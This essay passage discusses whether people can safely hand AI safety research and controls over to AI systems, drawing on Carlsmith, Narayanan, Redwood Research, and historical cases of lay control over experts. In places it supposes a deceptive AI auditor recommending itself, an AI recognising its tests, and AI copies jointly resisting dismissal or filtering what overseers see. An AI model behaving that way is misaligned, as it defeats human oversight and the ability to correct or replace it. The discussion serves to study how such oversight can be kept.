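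### The circle of trust

People need to trust an AI system before they let it do safety research, but they may need that research to find out whether they can trust it. Transformer calls this a "chicken and egg problem" and quotes Carlsmith's version, in which AI capable and powerful enough to help much with safety would also be in a position to disempower humanity.

Asking an AI system whether it should take over the work doesn't settle the question, because a trustworthy auditor and a deceptive one would both recommend themselves. The system could also present evidence, but someone else would have to be able to judge it.

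Carlsmith suggests starting with research that people can test. This helps more, because people can count how many planted faults a method detects without trusting the AI system that designed it. It doesn't fully remove the circularity, since people eventually reach questions that no experiment can settle, but by then they have better tools.

Starting with a system too weak to do much harm also helps. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues criticise, people confirm that the first system isn't scheming, and each system then helps to show that a slightly stronger one is safe. By the later stages, the researchers act much like a funding body judging the results of a grant.

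Each assessment in this chain has to establish that the next system is safe. If that system will also do safety research, the assessment must also establish that people will be able to judge its research on the system after it. A system could meet the first requirement and fail the second, for example if it were honest but its research were impossible to follow. The developer would then have no reliable way to assess the system after it.

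A long record helps people trust human experts, and it can help with AI too. If an AI auditor gets 300 independent tests right, people can be fairly confident that it fails less than 1% of the time, because a system that failed exactly 1% of the time would pass them all only about 5% of the time. That evidence may be good enough for auditing changes to a shop's website, but it is much too weak for a decision where one failure would be irreversible. The tests also mean little if the system can recognise them.

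So people can break the circle for work with frequent, visible results, and for systems not much more capable than themselves. Beyond that, they have to rely on trust in one system carrying over to the next, and nobody has shown that it does.

### Governing oneself

Even if both conditions held and everybody knew it, Narayanan would still object to some kinds of handover. He says in *What will be left for us to work on?* that a future in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people is "already dystopian", whether or not the systems are aligned, because of what it would do to human dignity and democratic government. He thinks people who accept that future and rely on alignment to make it safe are working against safety.

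He gives a related reason when he discusses science. He thinks human understanding is central to the purpose of research, and that automating it away as if it were an inefficiency would defeat that purpose. If people lost their understanding of the controls on AI in the same way, the public would be safe but would no longer know what the controls protected it from, or what it had given up for that protection.

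Narayanan says little about why self-government matters, but political philosophers have long discussed it. In the republican tradition, a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because he depends on the master's goodwill. By the same reasoning, people whose AI systems treated them well would still be unfree if they could not stop those systems. A second argument is that power over people is legitimate only if they authorised it and can withdraw that authorisation. Good results don't supply authorisation, which is why few people would give up elections even if a panel of experts governed better.

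Accountability is another argument for people keeping the work. Between 1999 and 2015, the British Post Office prosecuted hundreds of its branch managers for theft and false accounting on the evidence of faulty accounting software called Horizon. A public inquiry could later question the executives, engineers and lawyers about what they had known. If an AI system had written and tested the software and recommended the prosecutions, and nobody had checked its work, an inquiry could still have established what happened. But it would have found nobody who had weighed the evidence, and the people who had agreed to defer to the AI could have said little about why an innocent person went to prison.

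One objection is that democracies already delegate. Central banks set interest rates without asking voters, and most voters couldn't check the banks' models. People accept this partly because parliaments set the banks' goals and can change them. So the argument rules out delegating work on controls to AI only if people can't reverse it. The argument matters most for rules about what AI systems may do to people, and much less for whether a monitor catches a leaked file.

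Another objection is that self-government can lead to avoidable deaths. If human control of a hospital's AI systems led to ten such deaths a year, those patients would have died for a principle they might not have shared. People accept harm for the sake of a principle elsewhere, as when courts acquit some guilty defendants because the state didn't prove its case. But no one can say in advance how much harm would be too much, and those who defend human authority on principle should give the public an honest estimate of the harm to expect.

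Redwood Research's proposal partly answers the argument, because its AI systems would stay answerable to people who keep the long-run decisions. But the systems would be corrigible to "some group of humans", perhaps part of the US government. In that case, people in other countries would be subject to AI systthat obey a foreign government, which isn't self-government. Even the group in charge may have authority in name only, because the AI systems would decide what to show it and when to consult it.

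OpenAI has moved closer to this position. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman, in their November proposal for limits on AI, wrote that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that they asked other developers to make the same commitment. This differs clearly from the 2023 plan, which focused mainly on whether AI would be aligned. The proposal commits OpenAI to little until somebody defines when control has been surrendered.

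### Slowing down

Slower AI development would give people longer to build up a record with each system, train auditors and settle who should decide. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, writing in a personal capacity, argues for restraint because safety research takes time, and in some realistic scenarios humanity survives only if developers slow down enough to do it. He argues that anyone who accepts that such scenarios are realistic but rejects all restraint is in effect planning to die in them.

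Many people think rival countries can't slow down because each does better by racing, whatever the other does. Carlsmith replies that this need not be true if the danger is extinction. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50% if a leader's country rushes and builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. The leader values a world order led by her own country at 100, one led by the rival at 50, a mixed one at 75 and extinction at 0. If both rush, each is equally likely to win.

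| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| She holds back | 67.5 | 20 |
| She rushes | 50 | 35 |

She does better by rushing if her rival rushes and by holding back if the rival holds back, even without a treaty, so each side mainly needs to be confident about what the other will do. This depends on how she regards her rival. If she valued a world led by the rival at less than about 11, and the mixed order halfway between the two, she would do better by rushing whatever the rival did. Carlsmith adds that a leader who doesn't believe in the danger will rush regardless.

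Delay also does harm. Carlsmith estimates that about 0.75% of people die each year, and that civilisation faces perhaps a 0.1% yearly risk of a catastrophe unrelated to AI from which it would never recover. If a safe superintelligence would end both, a year's delay must reduce the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points to be worthwhile. He expects the early years of a slowdown to achieve that easily. But a pause that no longer reduces the risk should end, even if nobody has proved that AI is safe. He notes that Nick Bostrom, who counts only the interests of people now alive, would accept a few years' delay at most.

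He worries more about the practical problems. Enforcing a worldwide limit might concentrate great power in one body, or help authoritarian states that ignored it. The first problem also matters for self-government, since an agency that could stop any AI project on Earth would be hard for citizens to control. Windows on Theory considers a pause infeasible and doubts that governments would use the time well. Carlsmith thinks governments may become much more willing to act as AI changes people's lives, and that the highly concentrated chip supply chain gives them something to control.

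Smaller steps are already under discussion. On the same day as OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a law under which public agencies or licensed testers could block a model's training or release. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor. That is longer than the six weeks OpenAI has given one of its outside assessors and shorter than the four months it has given another. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, a Spanish-language report, says the main difference is that OpenAI would leave decisions to an agreement among developers, while Amodei would leave them to the law.

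A slowdown would leave open whether people should hand the work over. Carlsmith wants the extra time to go largely into safety research, much of it done by AI, and wants developers to have to satisfy a neutral third party before each new stage. People would still need to judge that research, but they would have more time to do it and fewer reasons to accept an answer they hadn't understood.

### Ministers, generals and juries

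People often control experts whose work they don't understand. A defence minister who has never served in the armed forces can overrule a general, and a jury can reject the evidence of a professor of medicine. If this works with AI, people could keep authority over controls long after they lose the ability to design or fully check them.

Sally Clark's case shows how such an arrangement can fail and recover. In 1999 an English jury convicted her of murdering her two baby sons. A well-known paediatrician had testified that the chance of two cot deaths in a family like hers was one in 73 million. He had taken the estimated chance of one such death, 1 in 8,543, and multiplied it by itself, as if a first death had no bearing on the risk of a second. The jury had the final say but lacked the knowledge to spot the mistake. Statisticians who had no part in the trial objected publicly. Her husband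 and a solicitor obtained hospital records with test results that a pathologist had not disclosed, and medical experts then interpreted the results. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 2003.

Lay control worked in the end partly because experts outside the case knew enough to disagree with the witnesses and had no reason to protect them. The equivalent for AI would be systems from several developers, trained in different ways, and people who still do some of the work themselves. This protection carries over only in part, because rival systems that learned from much the same text may miss the same things. It would weaken further if companies stopped training human auditors, because then no one could judge between two AI systems that disagreed.

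Liability is a second support. A doctor who gives reckless evidence can lose her licence, and an officer who disobeys a lawful order can go to prison. An AI system has no career or liberty to lose, and nobody knows whether threatening to retrain it would have the same effect. Its developer and the company that uses it can still be liable for damages, which gives them a reason to want accurate AI auditors, but the penalty falls on those firms rather than on the system giving the advice.

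The third support is the power to dismiss. In April 1951 President Truman removed Douglas MacArthur, the celebrated commander of the United Nations forces in Korea, who had publicly opposed his war policy. Truman could not match MacArthur's military expertise, but he had the constitutional authority, the advice of other generals who agreed with him, and a capable replacement in Matthew Ridgway, who already commanded the ground forces. Without a replacement like Ridgway, Truman would still have had the right to dismiss MacArthur but would have found it much harder to use.

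A general is also easier to dismiss than an AI system in that he needs thousands of people to carry out his orders, and they can refuse to join him in defying the government. If copies of one AI system filled all those posts, a fault that led one copy to resist would probably lead the others to resist too. Lay control can fail even with human soldiers, and generals have overthrown civilian governments in many countries.

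Lay supervisors can also judge some results, such as a lost battle or a collapsed bridge. For controls on AI, this works when failures are frequent, like wrong payments that customers notice within days, but it works badly for a rare fault that stays hidden for years.

People can therefore keep authority for a while over work they no longer understand, if they can consult competing advisers who really are independent, hold someone responsible for mistakes, and replace the system they rely on. The payments company could test whether it can replace its AI auditor by switching it off for a week every quarter and having its own staff and another developer's system do the work. If releases stopped for the whole week, the board would probably never dare to dismiss the auditor, even though it would still have the right to.
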